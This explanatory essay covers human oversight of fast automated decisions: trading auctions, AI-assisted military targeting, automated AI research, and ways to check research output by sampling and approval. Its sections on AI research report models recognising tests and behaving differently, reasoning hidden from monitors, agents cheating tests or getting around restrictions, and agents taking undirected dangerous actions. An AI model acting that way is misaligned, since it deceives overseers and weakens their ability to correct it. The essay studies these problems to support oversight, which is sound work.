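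They propose collecting orders and matching them all at once, for example every 0.1 seconds, with everyone in the same auction trading at the same price. In the example, the dealer now has until the end of the interval to cancel. A rival who is 0.0001 seconds faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 0.0001 seconds of the interval, which would happen about once in 1,000 times. Even then, the nine firms have to bid against one another, which pushes the price toward $101. Being slightly faster is therefore worth very little, and firms have to compete on price.

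Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would still be too fast for people to judge each trade. They probably wouldn't have prevented the 2010 crash either, because the fund company's program ran for about 20 minutes and could have sold in each of the 12,000 auctions held in that time. But the proposal does show that the speed of trading depends on a rule that people can change. Changing it is difficult, partly because exchanges earn money by selling faster connections and data. The large American exchanges kept continuous trading, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which had used batch auctions for years, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

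### A thousand targets in a day

Exchanges could cancel the worst financial errors of 2010, which cost money, but armies now use software to speed up decisions that nobody can reverse. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

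Maven grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to have computers search drone video for objects of interest. It now combines images and other intelligence so that staff can find possible targets, compare them and pass them on for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which an American army corps using Maven, with about 20 people working on targets, matched the output of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

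A thousand targets in 24 hours comes to one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen a target months before the war. If 50 teams had shared the work evenly, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. The number of strikes is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people examined the targets, unless it is reported with the number of people and the time each of them spent.

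One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations could all be true at once, but they have different implications for speed:

- Outdated intelligence can mislead a slow planner as easily as a fast one. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to get newer information about the building.
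- If people ignored warnings, then somebody had the right information and it didn't change the decision. This could happen because everyone was rushed, but also because the warning reached the wrong office or a commander dismissed it.
- Too much reliance on AI would come closest to a loss of human say. Automation bias could play a part, and a long list of targets would give people less time to check each one.

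Palantir rejects the third explanation as it applies to its product, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could be correct. A strike can be a disaster even when the software works as promised, because the software may accurately display a record that is out of date.

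Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Even if a person approved the strike, they could have done anything from studying recent photographs for an hour to just clicking a button.

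The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began. Without them, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a slower process would have spared the school. The most useful evidence would be a record of when the building became a target, how old the images were, what Maven displayed, who approved the strike and how long that person looked at it. After the 2010 crash, American regulators published a second-by-second account in less than five months, and exchanges could use it to repair their rules.

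### When speed costs people their say

People's control over fast decisions depends mainly on whether they can undo them. Exchanges could let computers trade freely in 2010 because they could cancel the worst trades that evening. They had to do so quickly, before buyers resold the shares and others relied on the prices. No one can undo a military strike, so any human judgment has to come before it. Many decisions are only partly reversible. For example, a researcher can withdraw a faulty preprint but cannot undo the treatment a patient has already received because of it.

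People can also decide in advance what a machine may do, and this works best when the machine can measure whether it is about to break the rule. A computer can immediately calculate that a stock is 5% below its recent average, but it can't so easily determine whether a building is still a barracks or has become a school. If it relies on an old photograph, it may get the answer wrong with no sign that anything is missing. The caps that preprint archives and conferences have placed on submissions work for the same reason as the limits on stock prices, because papers are easy to count, whereas a rule that allowed only important papers would need a person to apply it.

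The laws of war already contain rules of the second kind. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the addition, but its military manual also calls for feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on how many strikes a commander wants and how many people are available to examine them. If a commander uses faster software to triple the number of targets but keeps the same staff, the staff have a third as much time to verify each one.

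A halt helps only if it takes effect before the harm is done and, unless it is automatic like the one in the E-Mini, if somebody is willing to use it. An officer who doubts a target may have to delay an operation and defy a superior, and an employee who doubts an agent's report may miss a deadline that colleagues meet. Ranganathan and Ye suggest that companies build short pauses into AI-assisted work before major decisions and require someone to raise an argument against the plan. If the whole team has to pause, a person with doubts doesn't have to ask for time.

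Slowing down one step can cause less delay than slowing down the whole process. If an army required someone to spend 20 minutes examining each of 1,000 targets afresh, the work would take about 333 hours, which shifts of 14 people could finish in one day by working around the clock. Software could still gather the intelligence and propose the targets as fast as before. The examiners might miss an error, as people who approve AI's work often do, but they would have recent images, time to study them and, if their commanders allowed it, the authority to refuse.

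## Is oversight weaker when the research is about AI itself?

Oversight is probably weaker in AI research than in most other fields, though people still steer most of the work. AI companies use their systems to help build the next ones, so an improvement that nobody has checked properly can speed up later research. AI systems can also sometimes detect when people are testing them. How much control people lose depends on how far companies automate the research, and their accounts of this are hard to reconcile.

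### When delays compound

Suppose a chemist's AI agents find a better catalyst and someone needs six months to check it. The backlog of unchecked results grows, but the catalyst doesn't make the agents better at chemistry. An AI company whose agents find a better way to train models can use it to train the next generation of agents, which may find further improvements faster. Before anyone finishes checking the first improvement, the company may have built several more on top of it.

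Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, puts this into an equation:

dC/dt = k × C

C is how good AI systems are at AI research, and k is a constant. The better the systems are, the faster they improve, so C grows exponentially.

Even without such a loop, AI has been advancing fast enough that a slow check, however accurate, could describe a system its developer has long since replaced. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months, and that about every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Together these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months (1 / (1/7 + 1/8)). A company that kept pace with both would have about three times as much effective compute at the end of a six-month check as at the start. If automated research shortened the doubling time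 to one month, the company would have 64 times as much.

Lermen calls the assumptions behind exponential growth conservative, but the equation holds only if research gets no harder as it advances. Suppose instead that doubling C raised the pace of improvement by only 41%, so that √C replaces C on the right-hand side. If C starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, C reaches 36 after ten years, compared with about 22,000 in Lermen's version. The history of computer chips gives some reason to expect the slower kind of growth. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a skeptical Chinese article about self-improving AI, cites research by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and others, who found that keeping chips improving at a steady rate took more than 18 times as many researchers.

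Hardware could slow the loop too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. The paper concludes that both would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. Lermen concedes that the simple equation assumes AI researchers can overcome such bottlenecks. Even without an explosion, the loop would weaken oversight if it moved faster than the people who check it.

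### Ten thousand agents, a thousand readers

Lermen also estimates how much text people would have to oversee, measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes.

| | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| What agents write | 10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens a second | about 10^12 tokens |
| What people can read | 1,000 people × 250 words a minute × 40 hours a week | about 10^8 words |
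| Gap | | about 10,000 times |

If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing power, the gap would reach about a million by September 2030. Lermen treats a token as a word. A token is closer to three quarters of a word, but the difference hardly matters with a gap this large.

The writing speed matters more. Lermen's 1,000 tokens a second is a figure for one model on fast new chips, and it assumes that the agents hardly ever leave the hardware idle. A real swarm of the same size wrote much more slowly. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how about 10,000 agents at OpenAI worked for 88 hours in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 a second each, which is about 1/24 of Lermen's rate. Perhaps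 they spent much of the time waiting for computations, or didn't all run at once.

At that rate, the gap is a factor of about 300 rather than 10,000. Lermen's 1,000 people would still need more than three years to read what the agents wrote in four days. They would also have little reason to try, because the agents' result fits into a 166-page report, and the agents wrote nearly 800 million tokens for each of those pages.

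### Decisions matter more than words

Most of what agents write comes from searching for an answer, and it includes many dead ends. In another 2026 run that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an Anthropic model produced more than 600 initial ideas and about 31 million tokens of mathematics on the way to a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis. To check the result, mathematicians needed only the argument that worked, not the hundreds of ideas that failed.

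People can control research without reading all of it, so the number of consequential decisions is a better measure of their workload than the amount of text. If 10,000 agents each ran 20 experiments a day, and one experiment in 1,000 led to a change in the company's next model, there would be 200 changes a day. A thousand researchers working eight hours each could spend 40 combined hours on every change, so they might have plenty of time for the decisions even though they could read almost none of the text. If they tried to review all 200,000 experiments, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

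But somebody has to pick out the 200. If the agents do it, people have a say only over the choices the agents consider important. In AI research, an important choice can also look trivial. For example, a small change in which answers a scoring program rewards during training could affect how a model behaves in every later conversation.

A reader checking whether the agents misbehaved has to look at the dead ends too, because the final report might contain no trace of an agent's failed attempt to get around a restriction. A reader checking only whether a proof is correct can ignore them. Lermen's word count is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to check results, but a more reasonable measure of how hard it is to check conduct.

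Lermen expects companies to rely on other AI systems to condense the agents' work by a factor of about 10,000 before any person sees it. These systems could look for suspicious steps in an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But models don't always write down the reasoning they use. Researchers are also developing models that do some of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Agents told to make AI more efficient might adopt such a method for good technical reasons, and people would then lose one of their main ways to supervise the agents.

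According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, found a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They think companies can keep building more capable models if they design them to stay transparent, but that competition weakens the incentive to design them that way.

### Tests that the subject can recognize

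An AI model, unlike a chemical catalyst, might behave differently because it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote in about 1% of transcripts that it might be under test. Probes, which look for signs of a particular idea in a model's internal activity, found signs of this idea in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. People who relied on what the model wrote would have missed most of these cases, and might have assumed that it would behave the same way in use as it did in the test.

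This makes alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, harder to automate than research that makes them more capable. Agents can try thousands of changes to a model and keep those that raise its score on a programming test. The strongest models' scores on one such test, SWE-bench Verified, rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty has no comparable score, and a model that recognizes a test of honesty may pass it without being honest. If automation made capability research ten times faster and alignment research only twice as fast, capabilities would advance by ten years' worth of progress in a single year, while alignment would advance by two.

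Lermen probably draws the contrast too sharply. Agents can cheat on capability tests too, as they did with the shortcuts in Lean. Some alignment problems also have a usable score, and Anthropic has already had agents work on one such problem, which is how a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. The argument still seems broadly right, because people can usually discover that a program doesn't work by running it, whereas a dishonest model might go undetected until someone depended on it.

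Testing can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests took what the company called "dangerous actions that no human directed."

### How fast do the companies say they are moving?

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" but said that AI was automating some components of the company's work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and its own greater investment.

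In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu also credited it for the faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18 (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). He said that people would keep oversight of the process and didn't claim that it runs on its own.

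Both accounts could be true. AI might have become much more useful in the weeks after the October report, or it might speed up many tasks while slower steps, such as training runs, limit overall progress. Some of the four models released in five weeks are also variants that trade speed for depth, so four releases don't amount to four times as much progress. The two statements also had different purposes, since a company has a reason to play down automation in a safety report and to play it up in an interview about its new products.

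By September 2026, AI had written 91.3% of the code changes inside Google DeepMind, according to 虎嗅网. Only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning that they involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The remaining 88.1% are the basis for saying that people still steer or contribute to most of the engineering. But that group would include a request for which an engineer only typed "continue" three times, as well as one for which an engineer rewrote the core of the program. The figure is some evidence of control because it measures how often people took part, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

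AI's share of the code is also a poor guide to speed. Across Google, it rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025 and later to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, but Google DeepMind's capability index rose at a steady rate. If engineers spend as long describing and reviewing code as they used to spend writing it, AI can write all of it without saving any time. Some projects have clearly benefited, though. One complex code migration at Google took a sixth of the time that such work had taken a year earlier.

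Comparable figures for other companies are less informative. 虎嗅网 puts the AI-written share at Anthropic and OpenAI at 80% to 90% but doesn't give a source. Kwa estimates that effective output per researcher at Anthropic may have more than doubled, which would be a larger speed-up than Google DeepMind reported in October. OpenAI has set targets for automating research, and Lermen reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028.

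None of these figures measures how often researchers reject what the agents propose, or how often the researchers turn out to be right. Those numbers would be much better evidence of whether people still direct the work.

### What researchers expect

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of automated AI research. Some observers think full automation is coming and could make AI much harder to understand and control. Others see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of the tools programmers already use.

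In interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, cited by Lermen, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen. The sample is too small to represent the field, and people can call something an urgent risk without thinking it likely.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. But in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

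Mathematics may be a misleading guide, because many ideas in AI research, unlike proofs in Lean, can't be tested without an expensive training run. In a debate that Patel published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate for full automation, 2040, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The 20% isn't directly comparable with Clark's 60%, because a company could automate all of its research without causing an explosion if shortages of chips or ideas kept slowing progress.

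A small test from October supports some caution about the near future. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could automate the organization. Epoch AI concluded "not yet." These tasks are very different from designing a new AI model, so the test is more relevant to research jobs in general than to self-improving AI.

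Some of the people closest to the work want a way to slow it down. Clark describes a statement in which signatories, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on November 30 that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model for research on the next generation.

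This proposal targets the compounding problem, since a company could no longer use an unchecked model to build its successor. But a check that took six months wouldn't fit into the waiting period, and an American law might not bind companies elsewhere. 虎嗅网 distrusts the motive, arguing that established companies benefit from regulation that keeps out newcomers. That may be true, but it wouldn't make the waiting period a bad idea.

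### Assessors inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors see more of their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that measured programmers' speed, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

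OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in mid-November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The arrangements address a weakness in the evidence about pace, which otherwise comes mostly from the companies themselves. If Google DeepMind had a similar arrangement, an assessor with broad access could find out what the engineers behind its 88% figure actually do. Agreeing on a scope in advance helps an assessor answer a planned question but makes it harder to follow up on a surprise. The METR staff at Anthropic may therefore be better placed to notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

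Six people can't read everything a swarm writes, since at Lermen's reading speed they would need more than 500 years for the Navier–Stokes run alone. They can still interview researchers, review how the company decides what to train and release, and examine the records behind a disputed claim. Whether they find a serious problem will depend on how well they choose where to look, and probably also on whether employees feel free to talk to them.

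METR's staff have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR's staff have the information and skill needed for an effective say, and they can publish what they find, which may embarrass a company or prompt a government to act. But they have no authority to stop a training run.

Delays could also make the assessors' reports less useful, especially as AI research speeds up. A bank examiner's findings are still useful three months later, because the bank will probably hold many of the same loans. But in three months OpenAI might have moved on to a new model, and the assessors would be warning the public about the old one. A company may still have a good reason to ask for a delay, such as needing time to fix a security flaw before others learn of it.

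## How can people stay in charge of research they cannot read in full?

People can stay in charge by checking a random sample of results, requiring human approval only for work that could do serious harm, and continuing to choose what to study. Each method protects only some of the five decisions about research. Random checking has the firmest basis because anyone can calculate how much a sample reveals. There is less evidence for the other methods, and some are little more than promises institutions made in fall 2026.

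| Method | Decision it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a random sample | Whether to accept results as true | Experts' time |
| Tools for surveying many papers | Whether to accept results as true | Building and testing the tools |
| Human approval where the stakes are high | Whether work may go ahead; whether to use a result | Delay |
| Public influence on research goals | Which questions to study | Computing budgets, time to consult people |
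| Making authors answer for their papers | Whether to accept results as true | Authors' time |
| Limits and pauses | When to stop | Delayed or lost discoveries |

### Checking a random sample

Suppose experts pick 300 results at random from everything a field's agents have produced, check each one fully and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

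(1 − p)^300.

For p = 1% this is about 5%, so the experts can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they find no errors in a sample of n results, they can be equally confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

At six hours each, 300 checks take 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's work. They take the same time whether the agents have produced ten thousand results or ten million. The field in the backlog example, which has 2,000 results a month and time to check only half of them, could do all 300 checks in less than a third of one month's checking hours.

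If the experts found 12 errors in the 300, they would estimate an error rate of 4%, and the true rate would probably be between 2% and 7%. In a field with 100,000 results, they would know that roughly 4,000 were wrong, but not which ones.

Sampling helps much less with small batches. Checking 20 of their 53 items would take the Purdue researchers 60 working days. If they found nothing wrong, up to five of the other 33 could still plausibly contain errors.

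The 3/n rule also assumes that experts recognize every error they see. If they catch only 30% of faulty results, about the share of planted errors that the BMJ's referees found, a clean sample of 300 would show only that the error rate is below about 3.3%. They would need to check 1,000 results, which would take 6,000 hours, to bring that limit back down to 1%. Planting some errors in the sample would show what share of errors the experts miss.

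Experts who check 300 results perfectly still learn almost nothing about any one of the others. If one result among 100,000 is dangerous, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. For an even chance of finding it, the experts would have to check 50,000 results, which would take 300,000 hours. Even if the overall error rate is below 1%, 500 wrong results could all be about the same drug.

Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to audit AI reviewers by sampling and publish the reviewers' error rates. Each claim would carry a label showing whether a machine had checked its proof, agents had reviewed it, experts had audited it by sampling, or a person had read it. An engineer could then decide that agent review was good enough for a minor software improvement but not for a bridge.

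### Tools for seeing the whole

Experts can also use software to decide where to look. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe a tool they built for this and tried on 103 papers by FARS, an automated research system. In a run that began in February 2026, FARS produced over 166 papers in more than 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours.

The tool places papers on similar topics close together on a map, sorts the weaknesses an AI reviewer found in them, and plots how the topics and weaknesses change over time. For example, weak comparisons with earlier methods became less common in later papers, while tests on too few kinds of tasks or data became more common. Someone in charge of FARS could respond to these trends by changing its instructions, without reading all 103 papers.

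The tool also helps people choose which papers to read first. It scores novelty by how rare a paper's keywords are, so a keyword that appears in one paper counts 1 and one that appears in ten counts 0.1. Papers above the median for both novelty and review score are the best candidates for an expert's attention. But the novelty score measures rarity among the 103 papers, not in the wider literature, so an old idea could look highly novel if FARS had used it only once.

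The review scores come from an AI system too. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound, and that experts have not yet evaluated the tool.

Even a good tool for ranking papers can't replace a random sample. If an expert reads the 20 most promising-looking papers out of 103 and finds five mistakes, the expert still doesn't know the error rate of the other 83. Reading a few of those 83 at random would help show whether the tool ranked anything important too low.

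### Putting people where the harm would be

Gusev and Bernal Neira consider it impossible for a person to approve every result. They argue that people should decide where human approval is needed by considering not just error rates but also how much harm a result could do and whether anyone could undo it. In mathematics they see no reason to hold agents back, because correct results there do little harm.

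Tracking error rates isn't enough for oversight, because a result can be dangerous because it is correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected to select for toxicity instead of against it. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. Referees ask whether a result is correct, new and useful. If agents do both the research and the refereeing, nobody asks whether anyone should produce or release the result, unless people add that step.

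People can check results much more carefully if they review only those with high stakes. If 100 of 100,000 results could do serious harm, the 1,800 hours needed for a random sample would allow 18 hours on each of the 100. Reviewers would also avoid the long queues in which Claude Code's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires human oversight only for high-risk systems.

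Finding the 100 is the difficult part. If agents sort the results and mislabel a dangerous one as harmless, no person will review it. Rules that cover a recognizable activity, such as any experiment with a dangerous virus, partly avoid this problem because people can apply them before there are any results.

Gusev and Bernal Neira name four places where people could put such controls:

- The companies that run the most capable models can refuse dangerous work and watch for it.
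- Laboratories and suppliers can restrict access to equipment and materials.
- The few organizations with enough computing power for the largest runs can refuse to provide it.
- Regulators, journals and engineers can decline to rely on a result that nobody understands.

People can get around all of these controls. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can remove its safeguards, and rules about using results bind only the people who accept them. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that they don't know how to build reliable guardrails. But an imperfect control can still prevent a lot of harm, because someone with the design for a toxin also needs the ingredients and a place to make it.

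### What faster discovery does to an existing gate

In clinical trials, the need for human approval already depends on what is at stake. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan and the results of earlier tests, including those on animals. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must approve the trial. If the trials go well, the company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug.

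Reviewers who fall behind keep their authority if nothing can go ahead without their approval. A surge in new drugs would therefore affect the FDA's two decisions differently. A company can start testing a drug in people if FDA staff don't object within 30 days. If applications tripled and the number of staff stayed the same, they would have a third as much time for each, and would have to examine plans less carefully or put more trials on hold. But a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so overload at that stage would mainly cause delays.

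The FDA is unlikely to face a surge like arXiv's soon, because somebody still has to make each drug, test it on animals, recruit patients and pay for the trial.

The greater pressure may be political. If 100 promising drugs are waiting for approval instead of ten, each month of delay does patients more harm, and demand for looser rules will grow even though no drug has become safer. Some of that demand may be justified, since patients die waiting for drugs that work. But regulators would need to show that a shorter review still catches harmful drugs.

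### Who chooses the questions?

Sampling and approval do not protect the choice of what to study. In the Purdue runs, the agents chose the problems. This mattered little for one research group, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that on a larger scale, whoever chooses the problems sets the agenda of a field. They imagine an AI company that runs each new model on a hundred fields before release, with the prompt "make important progress." In some fields, the output could exceed a year of published literature.

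AI companies can do this more cheaply than their customers can. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a rough outside estimate that the Navier–Stokes run cost OpenAI about $1 million and would have cost a customer between several million and about $10 million. At those prices, a hundred similar runs would cost OpenAI about $100 million and a university or public funder several times as much.

The same problem shows how quickly a company can enter somebody else's field. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year using AI agents to study when the equations of fluid flow break down. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which its agents had produced in four days. Buckmaster says OpenAI began the run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's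 prompts to its coding agent. Whoever is right, a small team that spends a year on a question can't count on having time to decide where to take it next.

People can also set the direction with very little input. OpenAI reported that most of the hundreds of mathematical results it released in October came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

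Mathematicians have gained some influence over how OpenAI presents such results. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems and that a group of mathematicians would advise the company. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to create an independent group instead. The group's nine members take no payment, plan to publish their recommendations and are willing to advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly.

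The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the results. Its members have the skill to judge the results, but they say they have no decision-making power at any company. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* that they also will not advise OpenAI on how fast to advance its internal work in mathematics. They may therefore influence when and how mathematicians learn about a result, but OpenAI still decides which problems its agents work on. Public recommendations could put some pressure on the company if ignoring them would be embarrassing.

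The Clay Mathematics Institute has more authority, but over a narrower decision. In 2000 it offered $1 million for each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute said the Navier–Stokes problem "has apparently been settled" but that it would deliberately take its time evaluating the work and assigning credit.

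Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a committee considers awarding a prize only when a solution has been out in a refereed journal or an equivalent publication for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof published in a journal in January 2027 couldn't win before January 2029, even if computers had confirmed it. The one prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the proof went online.

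The institute's slowness does little harm, because mathematicians can use a proof while it considers the prize. The slowness also can't stop anyone from using a proof too early. But the institute's list shows that people outside the AI companies can influence what those companies work on, since two of the best-known AI results of 2026 were about problems the institute chose 26 years earlier. A health ministry could likewise offer a prize for a cheap malaria vaccine and set the tests that a winner must pass.

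Funders and national computing centers could also run agents over whole fields. Gusev and Bernal Neira favor doing this in public, with money for checking budgeted from the start. People outside the companies would then have some say in which questions the agents work on, but only if they chose those questions deliberately instead of telling the agents to make progress.

### Who answers for a paper?

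In November 2026, 36 early-career geoscientists published *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter about responsibility for AI-assisted work (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). They ask for people to critically oversee scientific claims and for authors to be accountable for them, whether or not AI helped. Authors would state which AI tools they used, for what, and how they checked the output. Universities would give researchers time for peer review and reward it. Qualified people would control consequential decisions.

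Seismologists use AI to detect when an earthquake's waves reach each station, then calculate the earthquake's location from those times. Even when the AI system assigns high confidence to an arrival time, the location may be uncertain because the stations are too far apart or the rock between them is poorly mapped. Zaccagnino and colleagues recommend comparing detections across stations and with human-reviewed catalogs. An author who can't explain those checks shouldn't vouch for the location, especially if emergency planners will rely on it.

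The "guarantee" means that someone has checked a paper properly and will answer for it. As Zaccagnino and colleagues acknowledge, it can't ensure that the paper is right. If authors took this seriously, the time needed for checking would limit how many papers they produced, even without a formal cap. A researcher who spent 100 days a year checking agents' papers, at three days each, could vouch for about 33, not far from the 24 submissions a year that arXiv's new limit allows.

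The weakness of disclosure rules is enforcement. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) describes a count of 50 policies from publishers and scientific societies, 45 of which required authors to disclose AI use. It also cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, in which only about 75 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed it. Some authors hadn't used AI, and some rules are newer than the papers, but the gap is too large for the rules to be working well.

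Random audits could penalize authors for errors they didn't check for, but infrequent audits aren't much of a deterrent. Suppose skipping the check saves an author three days, one unchecked paper in ten contains a serious error, and auditors examine one paper in 50. An author who skips the check then has a 1 in 500 chance of getting caught per paper. If the author cared only about time, the penalty would have to take away more than 1,500 working days, or about seven years, to make checking worthwhile. Auditing half of the papers that regulators or engineers plan to use would cut that to 60 days.

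Seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched the University Press Charter on November 12, according to Lord's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026). Signatories commit to putting quality above volume, keeping human judgment at the center of AI and supporting fair recognition for peer review. Lord counts 108 publishers from 26 countries, while the Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026) gives 138 from 31 countries.

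University presses generally reinvest their surpluses, so they have less reason than commercial publishers to accept more papers for the money. But commercial publishers compete for the same authors, and a rejected paper can go to one of them. The commitments the presses announced also contain no numbers to show whether a press has met them. Each press could, for example, have outside experts check a random sample of its articles every year and publish the error rate.

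*Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* (Albanese, 2026) reports that several of the presses plan to discuss the future of publishing with British funders, universities and policymakers. Those talks may matter more than the charter, because funders and universities can stop rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

Legal liability could make it profitable to check results that become products. In the earlier example of the AI-written safety analysis, the firm would save money by checking if the law made it pay for more than half the damage. But a laboratory with $1 million in assets can't pay for $100 million of harm, so the law would also have to require insurance.

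Liability law applies much less easily to research papers than to software. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of a paper. That may be sensible, because researchers who feared being sued over every honest mistake would publish less, including fewer of their doubts about other people's work.

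### Should people slow production down?

Limits and pauses would address the imbalance directly. The case for them is strongest where institutions need time to adapt or where people could lose something they can't easily recover. At a meeting of mathematicians at OpenAI's offices in August, the mathematician Daniel Litt warned of a possible future in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a worst case, but a field that stopped training people for ten years couldn't get its experts back just by resuming training, because new ones would need years of study and might have nobody to teach them.

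A pause helps only if people use it to improve checking. In the backlog example, a field adds 1,000 unchecked results a month and has a backlog of 12,000 after a year. Its researchers could check 6,000 of them during a six-month pause, but the backlog would return to 12,000 six months after production resumed. If better tools halved the time per check, they could clear the backlog during the pause and keep up with new results afterwards.

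Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that a company, funder or field that holds back "does not slow the work down" but leaves it to others. The price of a run falls every year, so more organizations can afford one. If the price halved each year, a $10 million run would cost about $310,000 after five years. Slowing production would require all of these organizations to agree, and Gusev and Bernal Neira see no reason anyone would seek such an agreement where correct results do little harm.

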